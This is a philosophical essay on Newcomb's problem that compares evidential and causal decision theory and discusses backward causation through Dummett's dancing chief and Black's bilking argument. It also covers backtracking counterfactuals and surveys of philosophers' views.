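# Choosing after the prediction: backward causation and the meaning of "should" in Newcomb's problem

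## Newcomb's problem and the question about choice

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how people ought to choose when they are unsure of the outcome. You face two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before you came in, a predictor with an excellent record forecast your choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it forecast that you would take both. You know all this when you choose.

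By the time you choose, the million is either in the box or not, and nothing you do can change that. Yet people who take one box nearly always leave with the million, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. It is unclear what it could mean, at that point, to say that you should take one box or both, or whether you have much of a choice if the predictor foresaw your decision.

William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised the problem in 1960, according to the New Statesman (2025). The Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick heard of it at a party and published it in 1969 in an article called "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick returned to the problem in 1974 in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a guest piece for Martin Gardner's Scientific American column,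 for which he read more than 650 pages of readers' letters. He wrote that publishing the puzzle had rid him of it, but that the letters had started him thinking about it again.

### The rules

Nozick's game runs in a fixed order: examination, prediction, filling, choice. For the examination he suggests a graduate student from another planet, who measures the state of your brain in order to test a theory of human psychology. This visitor forecasts your choice, fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, and only then do you choose. These are the payoffs:

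| | The predictor expected one box | The predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Tossing a coin won't help you. If the predictor expects you to leave the matter to some random event, the opaque box stays empty.

The pause between the filling and the choice has to be long enough for thought. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, gives the chooser ample time after the predictor has filled the boxes, with pencil and paper if she wants them, because any thinking she did earlier might have influenced the forecast in the perfectly ordinary way. Some of Gardner's readers had noticed this. If the predictor examined them after they had begun to consider the problem, they said, they would do their best to decide on one box, and a few of them hoped to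 change their minds at the last minute and take both. (Nozick remarked that they gave the predictor too little credit.)

Nozick asks only that you have enormous confidence in the predictor, who is almost certainly right about you. Because the predictor can still be wrong, all four payoffs are possible, even if two of them, $1,001,000 and $0, are rare. If the predictor were infallible, those two could never occur, and an argument that relied on them would be comparing your prospects with impossible outcomes.

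### Two calculations

On evidential decision theory (EDT), you should do the act whose performance would be the best news. To find out how good the news would be, you use the probability of each outcome conditional on your having done the act. Neal writes *R* for the probability that the predictor is correct, and takes it to be the same for people who take one box and people who take two. If you take one box, your chance of the million is *R*. If you take both, the million is there only if the predictor has slipped, and the chance of that is 1 − *R*. So the expected sums are:

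- one-boxing: *R* × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: (1 − *R*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The two expected values are equal when 2*R* × 1,000,000 = 1,001,000, which gives *R* = 0.5005. One-boxing has the higher expected value whenever *R* is above that, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. At *R* = 0.8, one-boxing is ahead by $800,000 to $201,000, and at *R* = 0.99 by $990,000 to $11,000. These figures assume that each extra dollar is worth as much to you as the last one. Otherwise the threshold moves. Many of Gardner's correspondents did this calculation and thought it solved the problem.

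On causal decision theory (CDT), you should do what can be expected to cause the best results, holding fixed whatever your act does not cause. Your act does not cause the box to be full or empty. So whatever probability *p* you give to its being full, the same *p* goes into both lines:

- one-boxing: *p* × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

In each column of the payoff table, two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing, so it is ahead by $1,000 whatever the value of *p*. Nozick calls this the dominance argument.

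The essay *Can you control the past?* traces the disagreement to the word "if". CDT relies on counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. To judge whether "If I had left home ten minutes earlier, I would have caught the train" is true, you keep the timetable fixed and change only when you left. CDT holds the contents of the opaque box fixed in the same way. EDT uses "if" as we do when we draw conclusions from what we learn. If a colleague caught the early train, she probably left home early, although catching the train did not make her leave early.

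Nozick used a case about inheritance to explain why someone might set aside evidence as good as the predictor's record. A man knows that one of two men is his father, but not which. One of them died in middle age of a painful genetic disease, and in the story the gene for it also inclines people toward scholarship. The son would somewhat rather be an academic than a professional baseball player. Choosing baseball would be evidence that the healthy man was his father, but Nozick thinks it "perfectly wild" to choose it for that reason. The choice changes what the son has reason to believe about his genes, not the genes themselves.

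Nozick thought that the dominance argument carries over to Newcomb's problem, but he cautioned that whatever makes one case easy and another hard may also be a reason to decide them differently. Anyone who offers the easy case therefore has to explain what makes the other one hard. He also corrected the common misreading that the two-boxer hopes to outwit the predictor. She expects to go home with $1,000 and still thinks it best to take both boxes.

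### Why the prediction must not depend on the choice

The causal calculation depends on the claim that your choice does not affect the forecast. Nozick said in 1969, as Neal notes, that he would not consider backward causation, in which a cause comes after its effect. But he allowed that, for some choices, it might be the only justification for rejecting the dominance argument.

The philosopher John Leslie (1991) points out that there would be no paradox if we knew that the choice caused the earlier prediction. Taking both boxes would then cause the opaque box to be empty, even though it was empty before the choice. A causal decision theorist would take one box like everybody else, since causal decision theory holds fixed only what the act does not cause. Causal and evidential decision theory disagree because Nozick excludes backward causation, and the one-boxer must then explain what her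 choice does for her if it doesn't put the money in the box.

Some one-boxers may never have accepted that backward causation is ruled out. Of the first 148 letters to Scientific American that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. (The other writers proposed to cheat, or thought that the conditions or the predictor were impossible.) *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews two later experiments that also found one-boxers in the majority. In 1979 MacCrimmon and Larson counted 17 among 19 participants, and in 1992 Shafir and Tversky, who made the predictor a computer program to discourage thoughts of backward causation, counted 26 among 40. The paper also reports two new studies. Most participants took one box in one study, but most took both in the other, which controlled better for beliefs about backward causation. The paper proposes that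 people are more likely to take both boxes the more firmly a story rules out such causation. This explanation is tentative, and the older samples were very small, but if it is right, much of the popular support for one box comes from people who think their choice could affect the prediction, which the problem rules out.

More philosophers favour two boxes than one. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 31.4% of 931 respondents accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 21.3% accepted or leaned towards one, and almost half gave some other answer. Skeptic Ink reprinted the table in *biggest ever survey of philosophers results* (2013). The survey ran again in 2020, and *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) describes the results. Among 1,071 respondents, 39.0% favoured two boxes and 31.2% favoured one, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. Another 714 skipped the question or didn't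 know the problem well enough to answer.

The organisers warn against comparing the two polls directly, because the populations differed. For departments comparable with those of 2009, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports 43% for two boxes and 28% for one. Among the 48 decision theorists in the wider group, the split was 73% to 21%. Undergraduates divided almost evenly in the earlier survey, where *Philosophers and atheists break for two-boxing* gives 40 for one box and 35 for two, out of 217. These figures are consistent with two explanations. Study may bring people round to the right answer, or people who find the dominance argument compelling may be the ones who become decision theorists.

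### What the arithmetic leaves open

Both calculations are arithmetically correct. The two sides disagree about which probabilities to use, and that disagreement depends on three questions.

Nobody thinks that choosing now can undo a prediction already made. A one-boxer might think that her choice is a cause of the prediction, but Nozick's stipulation rules this out. Or she might think that the prediction depends on her choice in a non-causal way that a sensible person would take into account. She would then have to say how this dependence differs from the connection between the son's career and his genes.

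The worry that a predicted choice is not really a choice usually comes from determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including choices. Suppose you ordered soup at lunch today. If determinism is true, the state of the world a thousand years ago, together with the laws, already ruled out your ordering the salad. Compatibilists hold that an act can be free even if determinism is true. For them, it can be enough that you read the menu, wanted soup and were not forced to order it. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, 59% of those who answered the question accepted compatibilism or leaned towards it.

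Nozick observed that a good predictor doesn't establish determinism, and that determinism doesn't guarantee prediction, since events might follow laws from which nobody could compute them in advance. Neal's chooser is free "in the ordinary sense", meaning she can reconsider the question and reach a different conclusion, whether or not determinism is true. Some of Gardner's correspondents thought that predictability ruled out genuine choice. Nozick replied that this is hard to argue, because choices appear to be what the predictor predicts. The novelist Isaac Asimov, who called himself a determinist, wrote that he would take both boxes without hesitation as a futile vote for free will, though he expected to find the opaque box empty.

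Much of this depends on what we count as an option, meaning an act that is open to the agent when deciding. If you are waiting for a bus, walking home is an option and flying home by flapping your arms is not. Now suppose you are going to wait, and someone who knows you well is sure of it. Most of us would still say you could walk. Anyone who claims that the person in front of the boxes has less of a choice than you do needs to argue for it.

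The word "should" can be evaluative or deliberative. The evaluative "should" ranks acts, characters or programs as better or worse, whether or not anyone can still act on the ranking. For example, a night watchman who sleeps heavily should have been a light sleeper, and this is true even at midnight, when he is already on duty. The deliberative "should" is used to answer an agent who is still deciding what to do. If the watchman asks what he should do now, the answer is to make some coffee.

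Causal decision theorists rely on something close to this when they explain why losing money doesn't count against their view. James Joyce, in a 1999 passage quoted in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, separates the value of an act as news from its value as an object of choice. His two-boxer admits that it would have been better to be the one-boxing type, but says this gives her no reason to take one box once she faces the choice. Richard Jeffrey, an early evidential theorist, had denied in 1965 that a deliberating agent can separate the two, "for he makes the news". The paper that quotes Joyce looked for the distinction among non-philosophers who had taken both boxes and did not find it, which suggests that ordinary two-boxers don't separate the two either.

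The deliberative "should" also raises the worry about options again. In the 2020 survey, 63% of the philosophers who answered accepted that "ought" implies "can". If they are right, advice to take one box is sound only if the person can take only one. This condition also applies to someone who is about to take both, as the predictor has correctly foreseen.

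## The dancing chief: acting now so that something should have happened

Nozick stipulated that Newcomb's problem involves no backward causation. That leaves open whether backward causation is possible, and whether anyone could sensibly act on it. Five years before Nozick's article appeared, the philosopher Michael Dummett asked in *Bringing About the Past* (1964) whether it could ever make sense to do one thing now in order that another should have happened earlier.

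Dummett began with the example of a father who hears on the radio that a ship went down in the Atlantic two hours ago and that there were a few survivors. His son was on board, and he prays at once that his son should not have drowned. Dummett had heard that orthodox Jewish theologians call such a prayer blasphemous, because it mocks God by asking for something logically impossible, a change in the past.

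Changing the past is impossible because, as Brian Garrett explains in *Fatalism*, the changed event would both have occurred and not have occurred. But the father is asking God to have kept the boy alive at the time of the disaster, not to take a drowned son and make him not have drowned. If God did keep the boy alive, the past has not changed. There was only one course of events, and in it the boy survived, partly because his father was going to pray. The prayer would then have affected the past by being a cause of what happened.

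The same distinction applies to the future, where nobody finds it troubling. If you mend the roof on Saturday and the house is dry inside on Sunday, it is dry because you mended the roof. But you didn't change Sunday from wet to dry, since it was always going to be dry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001) makes the general point that we never think of a cause as making the future different from what it will be.

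The father can explain how his prayer might work. God knows everything, so at the time of the shipwreck God knew the prayer was coming. Dummett remarked that the same reasoning would apply to things we do so that another person should have foreseen them and acted accordingly, which is close to what a one-boxer hopes for. He didn't pursue this. He wanted to know whether acting for the sake of the past is absurd in itself, however it might work.

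### The air-raid argument

During the bombing of London, according to Dummett, a certain argument for fatalism was very popular. The siren sounds and you set off for the shelter. A fatalist stops you and reasons like this:

1. Either a bomb is going to kill you in this raid or none is.
2. If one is going to kill you, it will kill you whatever precautions you take. So your precautions will be ineffective.
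3. If none is going to kill you, none will, even if you take no precautions. So your precautions will be superfluous.
4. Either way, there is no point in taking precautions.

Some philosophers reject step 1 because they think statements about the future are not yet true or false. Dummett set this objection aside, since the fatalist can start again from what will *turn out* to be true. Step 1 is also less threatening than it looks, because it requires only what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a determinate future, in which there is a fact about what you will do tomorrow. It does not require a determined future, in which something today is causally sufficient for your doing it. Your own decision tomorrow may make the statement about you true.

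The mistake is in the move from the first sentence of step 3 to the second. Suppose a woman will spend the night in the shelter and survive, while a bomb flattens her bedroom. No bomb will kill her, so on a weak reading of "if", it follows that if she stays in bed, no bomb will kill her. On this reading, a conditional is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. Since she won't stay in bed, "If she stays in bed, a bomb will kill her" is also true. Both conditionals are true even though they look contradictory, so the truth of the first gives her no reason to think the shelter useless.

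If we read "if" as a counterfactual, the fatalist goes wrong even earlier. From the fact that no bomb will kill her, it doesn't follow that none would have killed her if she had stayed in bed. Dummett preferred to make his point with the weak "if", because the counterfactual is notoriously hard to define. On both readings, the fatalist takes her survival as given and asks what the shelter could add, even though the shelter may be the reason she survives.

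### The chief and his evidence

Dummett then replaces the prayer with magic. In an imaginary tribe, the young men go on a lion hunt every second year to prove their manhood. They travel for two days, hunt for two days and spend two days coming home. Observers go with them and report to the chief whether they were brave. The chief dances for all six days to make them brave, although the hunting ends on the fourth.

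Dummett grants the chief his belief that a dance can influence someone two days' journey away, silly as it may seem to us. He asks whether the last two days of dancing involve a further absurdity, one that we could get the chief to see without attacking his other beliefs about causes.

Suppose some visitors try to persuade the chief that only the first four days of dancing can do any good. He agrees that he wouldn't dance after the party had returned, because by then he would know how the young men had behaved. But he replies that dancing for only four days has gone badly before. An earlier chief took the visitors' view and did so for several years, with disastrous results. The present chief has twice fallen ill after four days and had to stop, and both times the young men turned out to have behaved badly.

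The visitors fall back on the logical argument that the young men have already been either brave or cowardly. If they were brave, they were brave whether or not he dances now, so his dancing is unnecessary. If they were cowardly, it is useless. This is the fatalist's argument with the tenses changed, and it fails at the same step. If the young men were brave, then in a weak sense they were brave even if he doesn't dance. But it may also be true that if he doesn't dance, they were not brave, and his years of experience support this. They may have been brave because he was going to go on dancing.

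Dummett admits that this reply sounds like sophistry, but we gave the same reply to the fatalist. Someone who objects that the hunt has *already* happened is only repeating that one argument is about the past and the other about the future.

The two-boxer's dominance argument has the same form as the fatalist's, but she is not a fatalist, because she also assumes that her choice does not affect what is in the box. Without that assumption, she would be arguing like the man who tells Londoners to stay in bed.

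The philosopher Huw Price gives an example in *The practical arrow* that bears on how good the chief's evidence is. It is much like Nozick's case of the son choosing a career. Suppose that people who choose a certain kind of doughnut have usually grown up in Berlin. It would make no sense for a woman to choose one in order to have grown up there, even if she had forgotten where she grew up. People who chose doughnuts for that reason could come from anywhere, so the correlation would no longer hold. Price finds this idea in Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that a person's present choices are, for that person, irrelevant to any past event.

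The chief has better evidence than the doughnut eater. His predecessor stopped dancing after four days on principle, and the chief himself stopped because of illness. Neither reason had any evident connection with the hunt, yet the young men behaved badly each time. A few bad hunts are not much evidence, but they are the right kind, because something other than the young men's courage determined whether the chief danced.

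### Dancing after a bad report

If a later act really causes an earlier event, you should be able to wait until you know about the event and then do the opposite of what supposedly caused it. Max Black used this argument against backward causation in 1956. Philosophers call it the bilking argument, from a word for cheating, which *Max Black and Backwards Causation* (Garrett 2022) traces to a paper Antony Flew published in 1954.

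Black imagined that Houdini announces how a penny will land one minute before someone tosses it, and is always right. Suppose we have good evidence that his announcements don't influence the tosses and that nothing earlier causes both. Black argued that even then we shouldn't conclude that the toss causes the announcement, because once Houdini has said "heads", you can try to keep the penny in your pocket or learn to toss it so that it lands tails. If you succeed, Houdini is no longer always right. If you can't, his announcement must be influencing the toss, which would be extraordinary but would still put the cause before the effect.

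Dummett's visitors challenge the chief in this way by asking him to dance after the party has come home and the observers have reported cowardice. Nobody could test the Londoner in the same way, because she would have to pick a night when a bomb was going to kill her, and know this independently of whether she meant to go to the shelter.

The trial can turn out in several ways:

| What happens when the chief tries to dance | What it counts against |
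|---|---|
| He dances, and the young men really were cowardly | The link between dancing and bravery |
| His limbs unaccountably refuse to move | His power to dance or not as he chooses |
| A neighbouring tribe marches on the village, or a snake bites him | Nothing, unless such accidents keep happening after bad reports |
| He dances, and it emerges that someone had bribed the observers to lie | The reliability of the reports |

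If the chief dances once after a cowardly hunt, that doesn't refute his belief that dancing helps make the young men brave. He only needs dancing to make bravery more likely, and he already knows that it sometimes fails. But if he tries to dance after a cowardly hunt and finds that he can't, he has misdescribed what he is doing. The young men's bravery makes his dancing possible, and trying to dance is only a way of finding out how the hunt went.

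Snakebites would support the same conclusion if they were much more common after bad reports than after good ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar worry about a time traveler who keeps trying to kill his younger self. A shaking hand explains one miss and a fly in his eye another, but neither explains why he always misses.

The visitors expect the chief to lose either the link between his dancing and the men's bravery or the power to dance when he chooses. Dummett saw that he might keep both. Suppose that accidents seldom stop him from dancing, and that when he dances after a bad report, the report often enough turns out to have been false. Then he will no longer think it pointless to dance after bad news. He will also no longer think that he can decide whether to trust the observers before deciding whether to dance, because his dancing has become a reason to disbelieve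 them.

Dummett concludes that the chief cannot keep all three of these beliefs:

- Dancing makes it more likely that the young men have been brave.
- He can dance or not, as he chooses.
- He can find out whether they have been brave independently of whether he intends to dance.

If the chief keeps believing in the link between his dancing and the young men's bravery, he has to stop believing either that he can dance if he chooses or that he can learn about the hunt independently of his intentions. Dummett thought most people would sooner give up the link or the power to dance, because we assume that we can always, in principle, find out about a past event independently of our intentions, and we don't assume this about the future. He knew of no argument that would move someone who preferred to give up the independent knowledge, and he thought such a person could sensibly speak of dancing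 in order that the young men should have been brave.

Trusting his dancing over a bad report would weaken the chief's position more than Dummett suggests. The chief learned about the link from observers' reports. If his dancing can now outweigh a bad report, it becomes harder for any report to count against the link, and he has less reason to trust the old reports that established it. The chief remains reasonable in Dummett's story because the lies come to light separately, when somebody discovers the bribe; without such discoveries, he would just be explaining away his failures.

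### Replies to the bilking argument

Black wanted to show that backward causation is impossible everywhere, but the bilking argument is too weak to show this. Garrett (2024), in *Backwards Causation and Max Black's Abominable Conjunction*, points out that the argument doesn't apply to worlds where there is nobody to interfere, or where the laws of nature rule out interference.

Garrett also has an answer for worlds where people do interfere. Black thought it absurd that a later toss should cause Houdini's announcements on some occasions and not others. Garrett compares this to a lamp that one switch normally lights, but a second switch lights when the first is up. The lamp's being on then has different causes at different times, which nobody finds mysterious. Similarly, the toss might cause the announcement on most days, and the act of preventing the toss might cause it on the others. A lightning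 strike or the tosser's death would have to be able to cause it too, so Garrett concedes in his 2022 article that this kind of causation is "extraordinarily gerrymandered", but he replies that being strange doesn't make it impossible.

This may save backward causation, but it doesn't help the chief. Garrett himself concludes that if someone had prevented the toss, Houdini would still have made the same announcement. Likewise, the dance caused the young men's bravery, but if the chief had stopped dancing on the fifth day, something else would have caused it and they would have been just as brave. A chief who believed this could skip the last two days of dancing. He has a reason to dance only if the young men would not have been brave without it, and in Garrett's model they would have been.

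Rebecca Roache's *Bilking the bilking argument* (2009) describes a world in which people are free to try to bilk but always fail. Dummett had already imagined a world running in reverse, where apples roll along the ground and leap up to their branches, watched by intelligent trees that cannot interfere. Hanoch Ben-Yami's *The impossibility of backwards causation* (2007) rejected such cases. According to Roache, he objects that it makes no difference if the observers happen to be unable to interfere, because they could bilk if they were able to, and the direction of causation doesn't depend on whether they are.

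Roache therefore lets them interfere. A wall divides her world, and causes run in opposite directions on the two sides. Golfers on one side and cricketers on the other see each other moving in reverse. Each group includes a sceptic who believes that causation runs in his own direction everywhere. When a hole opens in the wall, each sceptic crosses over to prove it by preventing the alleged later cause of something he has just seen. They can't both succeed, because each would prove that the other's ordinary causation was an illusion. Nothing in the story favours either sceptic, so Roache concludes that neither can succeed.

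A critic could reply that Roache has described a two-way world without showing that one is possible. Even if she is right, her sceptics keep the link with the past because they lose the power to break it, which is one of the options Dummett had left open to the chief. She deliberately does not discuss what this would mean for their freedom.

### An agent who cannot look

To bilk, a person must learn about the earlier event before acting. On the fifth day the chief has not heard how the hunt went, and a Newcomb player does not know what is in the opaque box unless someone announces the prediction. Jan Hendrik Schmidt's *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation* (1998) retells the chief's story and invents a Newcomb game in which the player may look into the box but cannot learn what it holds. The predictors are dwarfs far too small to see, and they write the cheque in particles that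 no human instrument can detect.

Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of ignorance is essential to Dummett's defence. Abla Hasan (2018), in *Defending Backwards Causation against the Objection from the Ignorance Condition*, argues that several critics, including Ben-Yami, were wrong to think Dummett required it. Garrett (2016), in *Dummett on Bringing About the Past*, argues that Dummett does restrict what the agent may know, but didn't need to. Hasan is right that Dummett's chief can know what the report says, since after the trials he is willing to dance even when he has heard bad news. But he no longer believes that any report could settle the matter independently of what he intends to do.

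An agent who cannot look never faces the trial, so she never has to choose among the three beliefs. But she may still be wrong about what she is causing. A friend who can see into the back of the box would know whether the money was there, and telling the agent can't affect whether her choice put it there.

A Newcomb player can fairly reject the argument that there is no point in acting for the sake of something already settled. She then needs evidence that the link between the act and the earlier event holds when people choose for themselves, and she has to ask whether anything other than backward causation would explain it. The chief has some evidence of this kind, and Dummett gives him no rival explanation. The Newcomb player has more evidence, since the predictor has been right about many people who thought the matter over just as she is doing. But she also has a rival explanation, which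 is that the predictor examined each of them before filling the box.

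## The sealed box: why choosing now does not change the prediction

In the ordinary game, the predictor may have scanned your brain or asked about your children, but it uses only facts about you from before you choose. So there are three times to consider: before you meet the boxes, while you stand in front of them, and afterwards.

A two-boxer can argue from these times alone. The predictor filled the opaque box, or left it empty, before the meeting, and your choice at the meeting could change that only by backward causation, which the rules exclude. Neal also makes it a condition of the problem that only the money from this one game counts. Otherwise one-boxing could be an ordinary investment, since leaving the $1,000 today might convince the same predictor to fill the box if you played again next month. Under these rules, the only thing still up to you is whether to take the $1,000.

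### The friend behind the boxes

Slate has a version in which the boxes have glass backs and your wife sits across the table, where she can see into both. You don't know what she sees, but you know she would advise you to take both boxes. If the opaque box contains the million, taking both gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both gets you $1,000 instead of nothing.

Advice like this usually settles what to do. If a doctor has read your blood test, and you know she would prescribe the same tablets whatever it showed, you have no reason to wait for the result before taking them.

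In his 1974 Scientific American column, Nozick brought in such onlookers when he discussed Schrödinger's cat, which on one interpretation of quantum mechanics is neither alive nor dead until somebody looks. He pointed out that even a person who accepts that interpretation has to decide what to do when she knows that other people can already see into the box.

A one-boxer can reply that the friend's advice has a terrible record. If she had watched a hundred games from behind the boxes, she would hardly ever have seen the million unless the player was about to ignore her advice.

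One-boxers can also question the dominance argument itself, since arguments of that form sometimes fail. A student who reasons that she will either pass tomorrow's exam or fail it, and that in both cases she would rather have spent the evening at the cinema, forgets that passing depends on studying. Many readers of Scientific American similarly objected that dominance applies only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and that in Newcomb's problem the million is far more probable if you take one box than if you take both.

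You can also divide the possibilities by whether the predictor is right about you. If it is right, taking one box gives you $1,000,000 and taking both gives you $1,000. If it is wrong, taking one box gives you nothing and taking both gives you $1,001,000. Divided this way, neither act is better in every case, so neither is dominant.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who set out an early version of CDT in 1978, held that the independence has to be causal. Dorst gives their definition in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*. A state *S* is causally independent of the choice between acts *A* and *B* when "*S* would hold if you did *A*" and "*S* would hold if you did *B*" are both true or both false. In symbols, this is (*A* □→ *S*) ↔ (*B* □→ *S*), where *A* □→ *S* means that *S* would hold if you did *A*. Passing the exam isn't causally independent of studying, because the student would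 pass if she studied and fail if she didn't. The contents of the opaque box are independent of your choice if they would be the same whichever choice you made. Gibbard and Harper thought they would be, and most one-boxers who argue from counterfactuals deny it.

Not every two-boxer relies on this principle. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, give counterexamples to causal dominance and conclude that the standard argument for two boxes has a false premise. They still favour two boxes, because they link rational choice to guidance and to the actual value of acts. The friend fits their defence rather well, because she can see what each act is actually worth, and you know she sees that taking both boxes is worth more.

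### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Players who do what the friend wants nearly always leave with $1,000. Suppose that 500 people take one box and 500 take both, and that the predictor is right about nine in ten of each group:

| | Took one box | Took both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The opaque box was full | 450 people, $1,000,000 each | 50 people, $1,001,000 each |
| The opaque box was empty | 50 people, nothing | 450 people, $1,000 each |

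A one-boxer compares the columns, where the people on the left average $900,000 and the people on the right average $101,000. A two-boxer compares people within a row, because they faced the same boxes, and in each row those who took both got $1,000 more.

The title of David Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) comes from a taunt that one-boxers direct at two-boxers like him: if you're so smart, why aren't you rich? Lewis replied that two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million", because no million was available when they chose. In his view, the predictor had reserved it for people who would choose irrationally. He called them "pre-rewarded" to avoid suggesting that their choice caused the reward.

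Lewis then asked whether one-boxers would have to accept this answer. If a predictor could reward people for violating any theory of rational choice, being poor would be no evidence against a theory, which would help the two-boxer. So Lewis imagined a predictor who announces that, from now on, it will leave the million only for people who make the choice that EDT counts as irrational.

No predictor can keep this promise. Suppose one-boxing is irrational according to EDT. Then the million is almost certainly there if you take one box and almost certainly absent if you take both, so one-boxing is much better news and EDT recommends it. If two-boxing is irrational according to EDT, the reverse holds, and EDT recommends two-boxing. If EDT ranks the two choices equally, neither is irrational, so the predictor never leaves the million. Two-boxing is then better news by $1,000, so EDT doesn't rank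 them equally.

Some people suggested to Lewis that an evidential theorist could escape the contradiction by reasoning, "I'm going to do the rational thing, so there is no million for me, so the rational thing is to take both boxes and get my thousand." Lewis objected that someone who is still deliberating isn't yet sure what she will do. If she doesn't know which choice is rational, she can't also be certain that she will make it.

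People who follow EDT can therefore unexpectedly end up poor, but they can't expect in advance that their own choice will leave them poorer than the alternative. Two-boxers can and do expect this. Lewis regretted the result and called it a standoff, in which each side can consistently keep its view of the riches. *Richness and rationality* (2018) also defends this verdict, concluding that the argument from riches does not settle whether CDT is adequate.

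The table shows why it is hard to settle the dispute by comparing payoffs. The two-boxer's whole argument is that you can choose your column but not your row. But nearly everyone who chooses the left-hand column is in the top row.

### Two meanings of "if she had taken both"

Suppose Ann is standing on a diving board above an empty pool. Someone remarks that if she had dived, she would have been badly hurt. Her brother disagrees, saying that Ann always looks first, so if she had dived, there would have been water in the pool. Both remarks make sense. The first speaker assumes the pool would still have been empty, while the brother assumes Ann would still have been careful. The brother's remark is a backtracking counterfactual, a claim that an earlier event would have been different if a later one had been.

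If we hold the past fixed, a player who chose one box and won the million would have had $1,001,000 if she had taken both. She would have had only $1,000 if we backtrack, because the predictor would have foreseen that choice and left the sealed box empty.

Lewis argued in 1979 that when we imagine someone choosing differently, we normally hold the past fixed. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, quote his account of how this works in a deterministic world. We imagine "a tiny miracle", a local breach of the laws of nature just before the choice, which leaves everything earlier as it was. It is as though an onlooker had pressed a button and switched the player's decision after the predictor had left. Terence Horgan argued in 1981 that Newcomb's problem is better suited to backtracking, which lets the imagined past change to fit the choice. He thought it can matter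 more to keep the prediction correct than to keep the past the same.

Viger and colleagues take up Horgan's dilemma about whether the tiny miracle affects the predictor. If it does, the opaque box is empty and the player gets only $1,000. If it doesn't, the prediction is wrong, which conflicts with the predictor's record. But a predictor who is right 99 times in 100 is also wrong once, and the miracle would only make this game the exception. Viger and colleagues add that the record rests on a lawlike connection between what players are like and what they choose. The dilemma still fails, because the miracle is by definition a break in that connection.

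Even if the backtracking reading is correct, we still have to ask whether to act on it. Ann's brother may be right that there would have been water if she had dived, but nobody would advise her to dive so that there will be water. A one-boxer can answer that Ann is a bad comparison, because if she dived for that reason, she would no longer be someone who looks first, and her brother's remark would no longer be true of her. The predictor, by contrast, has been right about people who took one box because they expected it to have predicted that choice, so the connection has held, on the record so far, when people tried to exploit it.

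Philosophers disagree about how much the choice of reading matters. Many assume that if the prediction depends counterfactually on your choice, you should take one box, and that if it doesn't, the dominance argument for taking both is sound. John Martin Fischer claimed that a two-boxer can accept the backtracking counterfactuals and still take both boxes. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, calls Fischer's argument ingenious but thinks it fails. *Two-boxing is irrational* questions whether we have to read "if I were to take one box" without backtracking.

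Dummett, who invented the dancing chief, was a one-boxer, and he didn't think the grammar of counterfactuals could decide the matter. In a 1993 passage quoted by Viger and colleagues, he allows that after taking one box he might be entitled to say he would have got more by taking both. But he says that before choosing, he would be a fool to ignore the high probability that he will get only $1,000 if he takes both. Lewis didn't dispute that probability but thought it was the wrong one to act on, which is the original disagreement between EDT and CDT.

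### A different past without a backward cause

Chris Leong argues in *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation* that a one-boxer can say "if I took both boxes, the million would not be there" without claiming that her choice affects the past. Only one course of events is actual, and we construct the others when we consider what might have happened. The courses of events we construct don't have to share the actual past.

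Leong thinks they usually shouldn't. If we change only the decision, we get an agent who is the kind to go left until the last moment, then goes right as if by magic. To tell a story that could have happened, we also have to change her earlier life so that going right makes sense for her. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor would then have examined a different person and filled the box differently. We work backwards from the choice to build this story, but every cause in it still comes before its effect.

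This seems right. Ann's brother wasn't suggesting that a dive can fill a swimming pool. But the demand for consistency is less decisive than it looks. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, describes the general difficulty. If the laws are deterministic, standard theories of counterfactuals have to deny one of two claims that both seem true about what would have happened if you had chosen differently: no law of nature would have been broken, and the universe would still have begun in the same way. Lewis gives up the first by allowing a miracle, and Leong gives up the second by altering the past. As the title suggests, Gallow looks for a way to keep both claims, so someone who dislikes miracles doesn't have to backtrack.

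Leong supports the argument with the example of a student deciding whether to study or go to the beach. Like the air-raid fatalist, the student reasons that in a deterministic universe the result of Friday's test is already fixed, so she may as well not study. Leong replies, much as Dummett did, that the result is fixed partly because the student's decision is fixed. To talk about her having a choice, we have to consider both the course of events in which she studies and the one in which she doesn't, even though only one will happen.

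That is a good answer to the student. But studying causes her to pass, whereas taking one box doesn't cause the opaque box to be full, which is why the two-boxer objected to one-boxing. Leong's essay shows that we may compare courses of events with different pasts, but not that an agent should choose by comparing them.

In Nozick's case, a son may have inherited a genetic disease, and the gene for it also inclines people toward scholarship. If we build a consistent story in which he chooses baseball, we might give him the healthy father, but nobody should choose baseball for that reason. Leong could reply that the gene only inclines, so we could leave it alone and explain the son's choice just as well by giving him a good baseball coach. In Newcomb's problem, a good predictor would probably have noticed whatever we changed in a player's life to make her take one box. Her choice is therefore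 more tightly connected to the prediction than the son's choice is to the gene, though the connection still isn't causal.

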